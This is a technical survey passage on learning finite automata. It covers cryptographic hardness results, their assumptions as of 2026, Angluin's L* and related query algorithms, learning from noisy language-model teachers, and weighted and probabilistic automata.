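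Eve can use any hypothesis the learner outputs, such as a neural network or a page of code, as long as she can evaluate it quickly. An efficient PAC learner for DFAs, proper or improper, would therefore break RSA. Kearns and Valiant proved that such a learner could also be used to efficiently factor Blum integers and recognize quadratic residues. Blum integers are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 33, and quadratic residues are numbers that are squares mod N. A learner only slightly better than guessing would be enough for all three results.

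The argument also strengthens the result about small machines. By the counting bound in the previous section, any rule much shorter than the sample it fits is probably accurate on new examples. So if RSA is secure, no fast algorithm can reliably find a rule that short for data from a small DFA, whether or not the rule is itself a DFA.

This argument applies only to learners that cannot query the labels of strings they choose. With such queries, DFAs become learnable. Kearns and Valiant's proof also uses an unusual distribution, in which every string is a list of successive squares repeated thousands of times. The proof rules out a learner that works for every distribution, but because uniformly random strings almost never have this form, it leaves open whether DFAs can be learned from them.

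### Other assumptions, same verdict

The hardness assumptions about RSA, Blum integers and quadratic residues are closely related, and Attias and colleagues count them as one. They list three newer assumptions that also imply DFAs are hard to learn from random examples.

Two of these go through rules in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are like the three-alternative rules of the previous section but may have any number of alternatives. Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1990 that a learner for DFAs could also be used to learn DNFs. Their proof again repeats the input. With ten alternatives over 20 attributes, a DFA reads the 20 bits ten times and checks one alternative per copy. At each of the 200 positions, its state only has to record whether the current alternative is still possible, the current alternative has failed, or an earlier one has succeeded, so about 600 states are enough. Any proof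 that DNFs are hard to learn therefore also applies to DFAs.

Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz gave such a proof in 2016, based on random k-SAT. A k-SAT formula is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, each requiring at least one of k stated values to hold. Enough random conditions almost certainly contradict each other, but the proof assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify this for typical random formulas. In outline, the proof converts the conditions into labelled examples so that, if some assignment met all the conditions, a small DNF would fit the labels. If a learner finds no good rule, its failure certifies that the conditions are contradictory.

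Benny Applebaum and colleagues (2025) started instead from sparse parity with noise. In this problem, a string of bits is hidden, and each example gives the parity (odd or even) of the sum of a few of those bits. Linear algebra would recover the string if every example were correct, but a random fraction are wrong. The assumption, which they use in a particular variant, is that no polynomial-time algorithm can then recover the string.

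Neither proof covers uniformly random strings, since an input made of ten identical copies of a string is not uniformly random. A reduction from learning DNFs would not be enough to prove hardness in that case anyway, because, as Attias and colleagues note, DNFs may be learnable under the uniform distribution. The best known algorithms there are quasi-polynomial, taking around n^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

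In 2021, Daniely and Gal Vardi used local pseudorandom generators to extend the hardness result to the uniform distribution. For each output bit, such a generator picks k positions of its n-bit secret at random, makes the positions public and applies a fixed rule to the bits in those positions. With k = 5, the rule might add the first three bits and the product of the last two, and output 1 if the total is odd. If the five bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, the total is 3 and the output is 1. They assume that, for any polynomial output length, some constant k and some rule make the outputs look random to every polynomial-time algorithm without the secret.

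A learner for DFAs could distinguish the generator's outputs from coin flips. Each example is a list of five positions in the secret, labeled with the output bit. The learner trains on some of the examples, and its rule is tested on the rest. If the labels are coin flips, no rule can beat 50% accuracy on average. If they come from the generator, a DFA with the secret built into its transitions fits them perfectly, so the learner should do well. For a secret of 1,024 bits, each position takes ten bits to write, so each example is a 50-bit string. The DFA uses each group of ten bits to look up a position in the secret, records the bit stored there in its state, and continues with the next position. This takes about 32,000 states.

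A string of 50 coin flips can be read as a list of five random positions, so this argument works for uniformly random strings. This simplified version ignores the few strings in which a position repeats, which a full proof has to handle. The target uses a secret that somebody chose, but the inputs are ordinary random strings.

| Assumption | Who used it for DFAs | Distribution of the strings |
|---|---|---|
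| RSA, factoring Blum integers or quadratic residues | Kearns and Valiant, 1994 | Specially constructed |
| Random k-SAT | Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2016 | Specially constructed |
| Local pseudorandom generators | Daniely and Vardi, 2021 | Specially constructed or uniform |
| Sparse parity with noise | Applebaum and colleagues, 2025, through DNFs | Specially constructed |

A fast learner that handled every distribution would refute all four assumptions, so if any one of them is true, no such learner exists. The hardness result for uniform strings relies only on the assumption about local generators.

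### How firm the assumptions are in December 2026

Nobody has proved any of the four assumptions, and a proof of any one would also settle P versus NP. Researchers trust them because attacks on them have failed, but in autumn 2026 several attacks on neighbouring problems succeeded.

In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for factoring, which would break RSA. Recht (2026) points out in *Cryptopocalypse* that RSA is still in use because nobody has built a machine that can run Shor's algorithm on large numbers. If somebody builds one, Kearns and Valiant's argument will no longer rule out a learner that runs on such a machine. Shor's algorithm does not apply to the other three assumptions.

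*Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) also proves that an ordinary computer can factor N without random choices in N^o(1) steps, where o(1) is an exponent that shrinks towards zero as N grows. The best earlier exponent was about 1/5. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that Google Research posted two more factoring papers in late November, both produced by a system of AI agents. One gives a randomized algorithm that never returns a wrong answer, called a Las Vegas algorithm (Cook, 2026, *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization*). Its proved running time is in the same class as that of the number field sieve, the best method in practice, whose running-time estimate had relied on unproved assumptions.

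The new method is too slow to be a practical threat. Its running time and the sieve's are both e to the power c·(ln N)^(1/3)·(ln ln N)^(2/3), with c about 1.92 for the sieve and 105 for the new method. For a 2,048-bit number N, the sieve's formula gives around 10³⁵ steps. The new method's formula gives more than N steps, so by these estimates it would be faster to try every possible divisor.

The practical attacks of 2026 are more modest. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. In September, an Anthropic engineer used the company's model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes this achievement to coordinating computing capacity, not to a new algorithm. The article also covers rumours that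 an AI company has a polynomial-time factoring method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose blog set off the rumours, wrote that he had no specific information about any imminent danger to current encryption. Such a method would defeat the oldest of the four assumptions, but so far its existence is only a rumour.

The most striking failure was that of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet a list of conditions with three options each. ETH held that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a faster algorithm. Anthropic (2026) states in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core of its version on 16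 October without human input. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)), for k-SAT with any fixed k.

The hardness results for DFAs don't assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). They assume that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, which is a weaker claim and could be true even if ETH is false. A polynomial running time n^c equals 2^(c·log₂ n), so its exponent grows only as fast as log n. A running time is subexponential if its exponent grows more slowly than every fixed fraction of n, so it can be subexponential without being polynomial. For example, 2^√n is subexponential, but at n = 10,000 it is about 10³⁰, while n³ is 10¹². For decades, the best classical algorithms for factoring have been subexponential but not polynomial,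 and RSA relies on the lack of a polynomial one.

OpenAI's algorithm is at the slow end of this range. Its exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks extremely slowly as n grows. If we set the hidden constant to 1, the exponent is still about 0.31n when n is 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with over 300 digits. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so no computer could store an input large enough for it to save any time.

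The refutation bears on two of the four assumptions. The new algorithm solves k-SAT, so it can also certify that a random k-SAT formula is contradictory. It can invert a local generator too, because each output bit is a condition on k bits of the secret. It does both in subexponential time, so these tasks do not require fully exponential time. Daniely and his co-authors assumed only that they require more than polynomial time, and that assumption still stands. The algorithm does not directly apply to sparse parity, where some of the statements are false and so no assignment meets all the conditions. None of the 2026 results described above gives a polynomial-time attack on any of these three problems. Fortnow also stresses that the algorithm does not carry over to all of NP, and that the consequences people drew from ETH may be true even though ETH is false.

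Recent work on lattices is another reason to be cautious about hardness assumptions. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers confirmed an attack on a type of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explains that an AI found a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, while the generic versions, which have less structure to exploit, apparently remain unbroken. In 2022, he had asked why standards bodies would risk relying on the structured kind.

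Aaronson's point about structure is relevant here, although none of the four assumptions concerns lattices. Proving that a simple class is hard to learn requires a cryptographic function simple enough to fit inside it, and simple functions give an attacker more structure to exploit. It is riskier to assume that a generator is secure when each output bit depends on only five secret bits than to assume the security of a one-way function of unrestricted form. The result for uniform strings is therefore probably the least secure of those in the table. The general conclusion that DFAs are hard to learn is much safer, because it needs only one of the assumptions to hold. Still, decades without a successful attack by human researchers are weaker evidence for these assumptions than they seemed in 2025.

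### Automata that are easy to learn

All these hardness results concern the worst case, where the automaton is built to hide a secret and the strings are often unusual too. Learning can become easy when the automaton, the data or both are more ordinary.

A common method is state merging. The learner builds the prefix tree of its sample and goes through the states from the shortest strings upwards, merging each with an earlier state unless that would force two strings with different labels into the same state. For the machine that recognizes multiples of 3 in binary, eleven examples are enough. The machine accepts the empty string, 0, 11 and 1001, and rejects 1, 01, 10, 100, 101, 111 and 1011. The learner can merge 0 with the start state but not 1, because the machine accepts the empty string and rejects 1. It cannot merge 10 with 1 either, because adding a 1 to each gives 101, which the machine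 rejects, and 11, which it accepts. Every other state merges with one of these three, which gives the original transition table.

A sample that leads the learner to the right machine in this way is called characteristic. Every DFA has a characteristic sample of polynomial size, and Dumitru and colleagues cite several fast algorithms that find the smallest DFA when the data include such a sample. This is consistent with the hardness results, because random examples may take exponentially long to include the necessary strings.

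"Simple" examples avoid that problem. *Learning DFA from Simple Examples* (Parekh and Honavar, 2001) considers a distribution in which a string that takes b bits to describe, given the target machine, has a probability of roughly 2^(−b). The strings in a characteristic sample are easy to describe this way, for instance as "the shortest route to state 17, followed by the shortest string that distinguishes it from state 4". Naming two of n states takes about 2·log₂ n bits, so each of these strings has a probability of roughly 1/n² or some other inverse polynomial. A polynomial number of random examples will then probably include all of them. But the distribution depends on the target, so in effect the data come from a helpful teacher, and there is no reason to expect examples from an environment to be distributed this way.

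Yoav Freund, Michael Kearns and colleagues made a more natural assumption in *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (1997). An adversary may choose all the transitions, but each state accepts or rejects according to a coin flip. The learner watches the machine read random bits, sees the output after every step, and predicts the next one. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and makes polynomially many mistakes in expectation, even if nobody resets the machine.

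It works because random labels make states recognizable by the outputs that follow them. Suppose the machine has 1,000 states, and so about half a million pairs of states. If two states are followed by paths through 30 different states each, the chance that their outputs all agree is about one in a billion, so a coincidental match is unlikely even across all the pairs. A fairly short stretch of output therefore usually shows which state the machine is in. Dumitru and colleagues proved NP-completeness for the same kind of data, a single run with every output visible. The only difference is that an adversary controls the labels in their setting, while here the labels are random.

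Restricting memory can also help. A branching program of width w is like a DFA for strings of a fixed length with at most w states at each step, except that its transitions may differ from step to step and it may read the bits in any order, more than once. Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in 1995 that programs of width 2 are efficiently PAC learnable under every distribution.

With two states, a given bit value can only reset the memory to a fixed state, leave it alone or flip it. The program's output therefore depends only on the last reset and whether the number of flips after it is odd or even. The learner can search for a bit value for which such an odd-or-even rule fits all the examples that contain it, which takes only linear algebra. It then sets those examples aside and repeats the search on the rest.

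The method works only up to width 2. Ergün and her colleagues proved that a learner for width 3 would also learn DNFs, because the DFA for a DNF needs only three states at each position: still possible, failed, or already succeeded. At the time, this showed only that learning width 3 was at least as hard as learning DNFs, a famous open problem. Later work by Daniely, Shalev-Shwartz and others implies that learning width 3 is infeasible if any one of three assumptions holds. By Barrington's theorem, width 5 is enough to compute every Boolean formula, so a learner for width 5 would break RSA.

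It is still unknown whether random DFAs, whose transitions and accepting states are chosen by chance, can be learned efficiently from uniformly random strings. Unlike in the setting of Freund and colleagues, the learner gets only one label per string, for the state the machine ends in, so it has no running output from which to recognize signatures. In experiments Kevin Lang reported in 1992, random DFAs could be learned approximately from sparse samples. Dana Angluin and colleagues asked in 2010 whether such machines are learnable from statistical summaries of the data, and Benjamin Fish and Lev Reyzin conjectured in 2017 that PAC learning them is hard. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, October 2025) still described these as open problems. If Fish and Reyzin are right, automata can be hard to learn even when no cryptographer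 designed them to be, and a learner that sees only final outcomes would fail on most large machines.

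## Learning an automaton by asking questions

Random examples may take exponentially long to include the strings that distinguish a machine's states. The learner can avoid this wait if it can choose strings and ask for their labels. For DFAs, this is enough to make an apparently infeasible learning problem easy.

### When two prefixes lead to the same state

A learner that can see only whether a machine accepts a string can compare two prefixes by adding the same continuation to both. If the machine accepts one of the resulting strings and rejects the other, the prefixes must lead to different states, because a continuation has only one possible result from any given state. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two prefixes lead to the same state in the smallest DFA for a language exactly when every continuation gives the same result for both. Prefixes therefore fall into groups, one for each state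 of that DFA. If there are infinitely many groups, the language has no DFA.

In the machine for multiples of 3, the continuation 1 separates the prefixes 1 and 10, so state merging had to keep them apart. No continuation separates 10 from 101, because these are two and five in binary, and both leave remainder 2 when divided by 3.

The learner cannot try every continuation, because there are infinitely many. Angluin's algorithm L*, from *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), keeps a short list of them and adds to it only when an answer shows the list is too short.

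### L* on the multiples of 3

L* stores the answers to its membership queries in an observation table, with a prefix for each row and a suffix for each column. An entry is 1 if the machine accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise, so the learner can fill each entry with one query. The upper rows are for a set S of prefixes, and the lower rows are for every string formed by adding one symbol to a prefix in S.

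The learner treats prefixes with equal rows as the same state. For this to produce a DFA, the table has to meet two conditions, given here as in van Heerdt, Kappé and colleagues, in *A Categorical Framework for Learning Generalised Tree Automata*:

- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part. If one doesn't, some transition leads to a state that S lacks, and the learner moves that prefix into S.
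- The table is consistent if, whenever two prefixes in S have equal rows, adding the same symbol to both gives equal rows again. If symbol a leads to rows that differ in the column for suffix e, the learner adds a column for the suffix ae, which separates the two prefixes.

The learner starts with only the empty prefix in S and only the empty suffix. The machine accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1. No row in the upper part matches the row for 1, so the learner moves 1 into S and asks about 10 and 11:

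| Part | Prefix | Empty suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty | 1 |
| Upper | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | 10 | 0 |
| Lower | 11 | 1 |

This table is closed and consistent, and it has two different rows, so the learner's guess has two states. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it, so the guessed machine accepts strings with an even number of 1s. The learner submits the guess as an equivalence query, and the teacher answers with the counterexample 101, which has two 1s but is five in binary.

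The learner adds 101 and all its prefixes to S. Now 1 and 10 have equal rows, but adding a 1 to each gives 11, which the machine accepts, and 101, which it rejects. The table is no longer consistent, and the learner adds a column for the suffix 1:

| Part | Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix 1 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
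| Upper | 101 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lower | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | 1010 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | 1011 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The learner never sees the last column, but the table's three different rows match the three remainders. The table is closed and consistent again, and it gives the original transitions. For example, 100 has the same row as 1, so reading a 0 in the state for 10 leads to the state for 1. The teacher confirms that the guessed automaton is correct. The run took 13 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

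### How many questions it takes

Distinct rows belong to different states of the true machine, so a table for an n-state machine never has more than n distinct rows. Every counterexample adds at least one new distinct row, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries (Angluin, Antonopoulos and Fisman, 2020, *Strongly Unambiguous Büchi Automata Are Polynomially Predictable With Membership Queries*). If the longest counterexample has m symbols, S gains at most m prefixes each time and ends up with roughly mn. With k symbols in the alphabet and at most n columns, L* makes at most on the order of kmn² membership queries. The computing time is also polynomial.

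Most of the prefixes that a long counterexample adds are unnecessary. Rivest and Schapire (1993) showed in *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences* how to extract only the useful part of the counterexample. The learner replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the prefix in S that its guess treats as equivalent, and asks about each resulting string. With the counterexample 101, replacing the beginning 1 with itself gives 101 again, which the machine rejects. Replacing 10 with 1 gives 11, which it accepts. The label changed, so the remaining suffix, 1, shows that 10 and 1 are not equivalent, and the learner adds only that suffix as a column. Binary search can find such a change in a counterexample of a million symbols with about 20 queries.

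On the multiples of 3, this method needs 10 membership queries instead of 13. Together with the counterexample, they give the learner the labels of 11 strings, the same 11 from which state merging recovered the machine. L* finds most of these strings itself, while state merging needs a lucky sample or a helpful teacher to provide such strings.

With Rivest and Schapire's change, the number of membership queries is of order kn² + n log m. For a machine with n = 100 states, an alphabet of k = 2 symbols and counterexamples of m = 1,000 symbols, this is about 21,000 queries, ignoring constant factors, compared with 20 million for the original bound.

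Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues introduced L# in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021). It has the same bound but stores all observations in a tree instead of a table. It looks for nodes that are "apart", meaning that some continuation already tried from both gave different outputs. Nodes that are apart must represent different states. To match a new node to a known state, the learner takes a continuation that separates two known states and runs it from the new node. The output must differ from that of at least one of the two states, so each query rules out at least one candidate. There are about kn transitions to place and at most n candidates for each, which explains the term kn². According to *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026), L# outperforms L* and is competitive with TTT, another efficient descendant of L*.

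These algorithms also provide a benchmark for language models. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) let models make the same two kinds of query, up to twice as many as the better of L* and TTT needed. On machines with eight or nine states, both algorithms always succeeded, while no model succeeded more than 25% of the time. Stronger models have come out since, and a model that can run code could run L*.

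### Why the learner needs both kinds of query

A learner that knows a rule accepts exactly one string of 20 bits may still need 2²⁰ − 1 membership queries to find that string, because it can only try strings one at a time. Yet a DFA for the rule needs only 22 states. One equivalence query is enough if the learner may propose the rule that rejects everything, since the only counterexample is the accepted string.

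Equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn DFAs efficiently either, if RSA is secure. Replacing the teacher with random tests would turn a fast learner that used only equivalence queries into a fast PAC learner for DFAs, which could be used to break RSA.

Membership queries avoid this obstacle because they let the learner ask about strings that would never appear in its data. In the RSA example with N = 33, the hidden machine multiplies certain entries of a list of five numbers and outputs the last bit of the product mod 33. Eve can make examples only from lists of successive squares. If she could query the machine, she could ask about a list of five 1s with one entry changed to 2. The output would be 0 if the machine uses that entry and 1 if it doesn't. Five such queries would show that the machine uses the first three entries, which gives her the secret exponent, 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. But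 under similar cryptographic assumptions, even both kinds of query together are not enough to learn NFAs efficiently.

### Who answers the questions

In most applications, the unknown machine is a physical device or a program. Researchers have used automata learning to look for bugs in bank cards, passports and network protocols, and have extracted automata from trained neural networks by using the networks as teachers. Running the system on an input answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are the problem, because a bank card provides no direct way to check a guess about its design. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes answering them as almost always infeasible.

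The usual substitute is random testing, which weakens the guarantee from "exactly right" to "probably rarely wrong". If a machine accepts a single 40-bit password, a million random 40-bit strings have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it, so the learner will almost certainly conclude that the machine rejects everything. That conclusion satisfies the PAC guarantee for random strings, but it doesn't help someone looking for a hidden password.

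Engineers can get certainty through conformance testing if they assume that the true machine has at most j more states than the guess. A finite set of tests can then expose any error, but the number of tests needed grows exponentially with j. The password machine shows why. It has about 40 more states than the machine that rejects everything, and only one of 2⁴⁰ strings distinguishes the two.

Some machines can be learned without equivalence queries. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* considers machines in which a fairly short random walk visits every state. Every state then has a prefix of the walk that leads to it, and membership queries are enough to learn the rest of the machine. The password machine is different because a random walk almost never reaches its accepting state.

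A learner can also wait for wrong predictions and use them as counterexamples. Each mistake reveals at least one new state, so a learner of an n-state machine makes at most n − 1 mistakes on any sequence of strings, though it never learns whether its current guess is final.

### Learning facts about computations

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposes using this kind of learning inside "metacognitive" agents, which can act in the world and also run programs of their choice and observe the outputs. A planning agent has to know facts about computations, such as what a simulation would output under each of many plans, but it can't run every simulation. If the program behaves like an automaton, L* can use a few runs to learn a rule that predicts its output on every input. For example, after ten or thirteen short runs and one counterexample, an agent would know what a program that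 tests divisibility by 3 outputs on a million-bit number.

Running the program answers membership queries. Kosoy suggests the same two substitutes for equivalence queries. The agent can sample if it cares about a known distribution of programs, or wait for wrong predictions if it has to answer a sequence of questions about the programs' outputs. Computations suit this method because an agent can repeat them and, Kosoy assumes, run most of them without causing irreversible harm. She expects logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, to be astronomically inefficient because it learns from a fixed sequence of theorems. Her agent would instead choose which programs to run.

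So far, this is a research direction, not a theorem about agents. An agent that plans with a wrong guess may notice only that it earned less reward than it expected. To use L*, it needs a method for turning that shortfall into an input on which the guess is wrong, and Kosoy assumes that such a method exists. Many programs are also not finite automata. If the program checks whether a string has as many 0s as 1s, L* will keep adding states forever.

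Another difficulty is that the number of queries grows with the number of states, whereas Kosoy would like it to depend on the length of a description. Rivest and Schapire, in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, achieved something similar for machines in which every action permutes the states. Their procedure runs in time polynomial in the machine's diversity, which is the number of different tests it has. A test is a sequence of actions followed by an observation, and two tests count as the same if they give the same result from every state. For example, suppose a learner sees only the leftmost switch in a row of 20, and can flip it or rotate the row by one place. This machine has 2²⁰ states, but every test amounts to reading one switch or its opposite, so the diversity is only 40. This is not a general solution, because other machines have a diversity far larger than their number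 of states.

### Learning without a reset

L* assumes that every query starts from the same state. This is easy to arrange for a program but often impossible for a robot, which must continue from wherever its last experiment left it. Rivest and Schapire solved this with homing sequences. A homing sequence is a fixed series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine ends up in, whatever state it started from.

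For the multiples of 3, the sequence 0, 1 works if the learner sees the output after each step:

| Starting remainder | Outputs | Final remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | accept, reject | 1 |
| 1 | reject, reject | 2 |
| 2 | reject, accept | 0 |

The learner runs a separate copy of L* for each pattern of outputs. Before each query, it performs the homing sequence and uses the outputs to choose which copy handles the query. Each copy's queries therefore always start from the same state, as if someone had reset the machine.

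The learner doesn't know a homing sequence at first, but it can guess one. If the guess is wrong, the automaton can end in two different states after producing the same outputs, and one copy of L* will receive answers that no single starting state could produce. The learner uses this conflict to find inputs that distinguish the two states, adds them to the end of its sequence and starts again. Each extension increases the number of possible output patterns, so at most n − 1 extensions are needed. The method requires that the learner can get from any state to any other, because it can't study states it can no longer reach, such as those lost when an action breaks the robot.

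### Teachers that make mistakes

One wrong answer can make two equal rows look different, and L* will then create a state that the target automaton doesn't have. In *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023) point out that standard learners cannot recover when the same input produces conflicting outputs. They offer a framework that lets learners revise earlier observations.

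A small amount of random noise does limited harm. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) reports experiments on fifty DFAs in which each string had a small, fixed probability of being mislabeled. The learned machine was closer to the true one than to the noisy source that had answered the queries until this probability reached about 0.25%, above which it was closer to the noisy source. If the errors followed a pattern, the learner tended to learn the pattern, however rare the errors were.

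Patterned errors are a particular concern when the teacher is a language model. In *L∗LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) had a model answer membership queries about a task and combined its answers with expert demonstrations. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) used no demonstrations and studied the model's errors. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether various binary numbers were divisible by 3, repeating the question 30 times for each number. For several numbers, it was wrong more often than right. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers makes such errors worse. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority of a thousand answers will almost certainly be wrong.

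Their algorithm, CAPAL, compares rows statistically. If a tenth of all answers are wrong at random, two rows for the same state will disagree in about 18% of their columns, so CAPAL separates two prefixes only when their rows disagree clearly more than that. Counterexamples correct the remaining errors. In tests with GPT-4o as the teacher, these were the shares of DFAs that each algorithm learned exactly:

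| How the model answered | Wrong answers | L* | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, true or false | 15.6% | 7% | 25% |
| With reasoning and contrasting examples | 4.7% | 54% | 82% |
| By writing a checking program once | 1.3% | 68% | 93% |

CAPAL's proof of correctness requires exact answers to equivalence queries. Newer models would presumably make fewer errors, but they still would not supply exact answers. Kopystiański and Otop (2026) note in *Learning Tree Automata with Term Rewriting* that when a language model serves as the teacher, its equivalence answers are only approximations built from many membership queries. Their method learns automata that read trees. The user states rules that the target must obey, such as that the order of two branches doesn't matter, and the learner can then reject a guess that breaks a rule without asking the teacher for a counterexample.

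*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) gets counterexamples by running the learned automaton in the video game Minecraft. GPT-5.5 answers membership queries about whether a sequence of events fits an instruction. The system learns one automaton for a skill, such as mining diamonds, and another for a constraint, such as sleeping at night. It then combines them into a machine that tracks the states of both and accepts only sequences that both automata accept. In all five trials, the agent found a diamond and obeyed the sleeping rule. Agents that wrote ordinary programs, with or without added checks, never did both in the same trial.

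The combined machine is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint the system learned, which may differ from the one the user meant. If the system leaves out an event that matters to the instruction, the automaton cannot express the intended rule but may still pass every test in the game.

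## Probabilistic and weighted automata

L* learns deterministic automata. An agent in a noisy world needs hypotheses that give each sequence of observations a probability, so the natural candidates are automata that assign a number to each sequence. These are about as easy to learn as DFAs when queries are answered exactly. Learning them from random samples is hard in general, and much of the known hardness comes from one small automaton that outputs random bits followed by a noisy checksum.

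### From states to vectors

A weighted automaton of size n keeps a vector of n numbers in place of a DFA's current state. Each symbol has its own n × n matrix, and the automaton reads a symbol by multiplying the vector by that matrix. The string's value is a fixed weighted sum of the n numbers in the vector after the last symbol. A DFA is the special case in which the vector always has a 1 for the current state and 0s elsewhere, and the value is 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

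A weighted automaton can compute the value of any binary number using a vector of two numbers. The vector is (1, v), where v is the value so far. The matrix for bit b has rows (1, b) and (0, 2), so reading b turns (1, v) into (1, 2v + b). On 101, the vector goes from (1, 0) through (1, 1) and (1, 2) to (1, 5), and its second entry is the answer. A DFA can't compute this value for every binary number because it gives one answer per state and has only finitely many states.

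In a probabilistic automaton, the weights are probabilities. From state i, the machine outputs symbol z and moves to state j with probability M(i, j, z), and for each i these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that produce it. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), each state has one distribution for the symbol it outputs and a separate one for the next state. HMMs and probabilistic automata generate the same distributions, though one may need more states than the other. An HMM with actions and rewards added is a partially observed decision process.

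A probabilistic automaton is deterministic if its current state and the symbol it outputs determine the next state. Anyone who knows such an automaton and sees its output always knows which state it is in.

Some distributions generated by a finite hidden Markov model (HMM) cannot be generated by any finite deterministic automaton. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The first coin lands heads three times in four, and the second once in four. An HMM can describe the tosses with two hidden states, one for each coin, and no transitions between them. After h heads and t tails, the odds in favour of the first coin are 3^(h−t) to 1, so the forecast for the next toss depends on h − t. A deterministic automaton would need a different state for each value of h − t, and there are infinitely many possible values.

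Deterministic probabilistic automata are a proper subclass of probabilistic automata, which are a proper subclass of weighted automata. The second inclusion is proper because some weighted automata with negative weights define distributions that no finite probabilistic automaton can generate.

### The Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix of a function on strings has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix. Each entry is the function's value on the prefix followed by the suffix. The matrix is infinite, but its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, can be finite. Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved that the rank is finite exactly when some weighted automaton computes the function, and that it then equals the number of states in the smallest such automaton.

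In one direction of the proof, an automaton of size n summarizes each prefix in n numbers, and the value of any continuation is a weighted sum of those numbers, so the rows span at most n dimensions. In the other direction, the matrix has n independent rows that span all the rest. Adding a symbol to the prefix of one of these rows gives another row of the matrix, which is a combination of the n chosen rows. The coefficients of these combinations are the entries of that symbol's transition matrix.

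For the multiples of 3, three prefixes and three suffixes are enough:

| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix 1 | Suffix 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These rows are linearly independent, and every other prefix has the same row as one of them, so the rank is 3. L* needed only the first two suffixes because its rows must be distinct but need not be linearly independent. With those two columns, the row for 10 is all zeros, so it differs from the other two rows but adds nothing to the rank.

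The rank can also be far smaller than the number of states in a DFA. One example is the row of 20 switches from the previous section, with a machine that outputs 1 when the leftmost switch is on. Each column of its Hankel matrix records either the setting of one switch or 1 minus that setting, so every column is a linear combination of 21 vectors, one for each switch's setting and one constant. A weighted automaton of size 21 can therefore replace a DFA with 2²⁰ states. This partly meets Kosoy's wish for learning algorithms whose required resources do not grow with the number of states, but only for functions with low rank.

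### Exact answers

*On Learning Polynomial Recursive Programs* (Buna-Marginean, Cheval and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a classical result that weighted automata can be learned in polynomial time from membership and equivalence queries. For these automata, a membership query returns the string's value, and a counterexample is a string to which the learner's guess gives the wrong value.

The learner keeps a set of prefixes whose rows are linearly independent on its current suffixes. It solves linear equations to write each new row as a linear combination of the old ones, whereas L* looks for an equal row. Suppose it is learning the binary-value function and has the empty string and 1 as both its prefixes and its suffixes. The rows are (0, 1) and (1, 3). The row for 10 is (2, 5), which is twice the second row minus the first, and the row for 11 is (3, 7), which is three times the second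 row minus twice the first. Eight membership queries fill the table, and the resulting automaton gives the right value for every binary number. Each counterexample raises the rank of the table by at least one, so the learner makes at most n wrong guesses.

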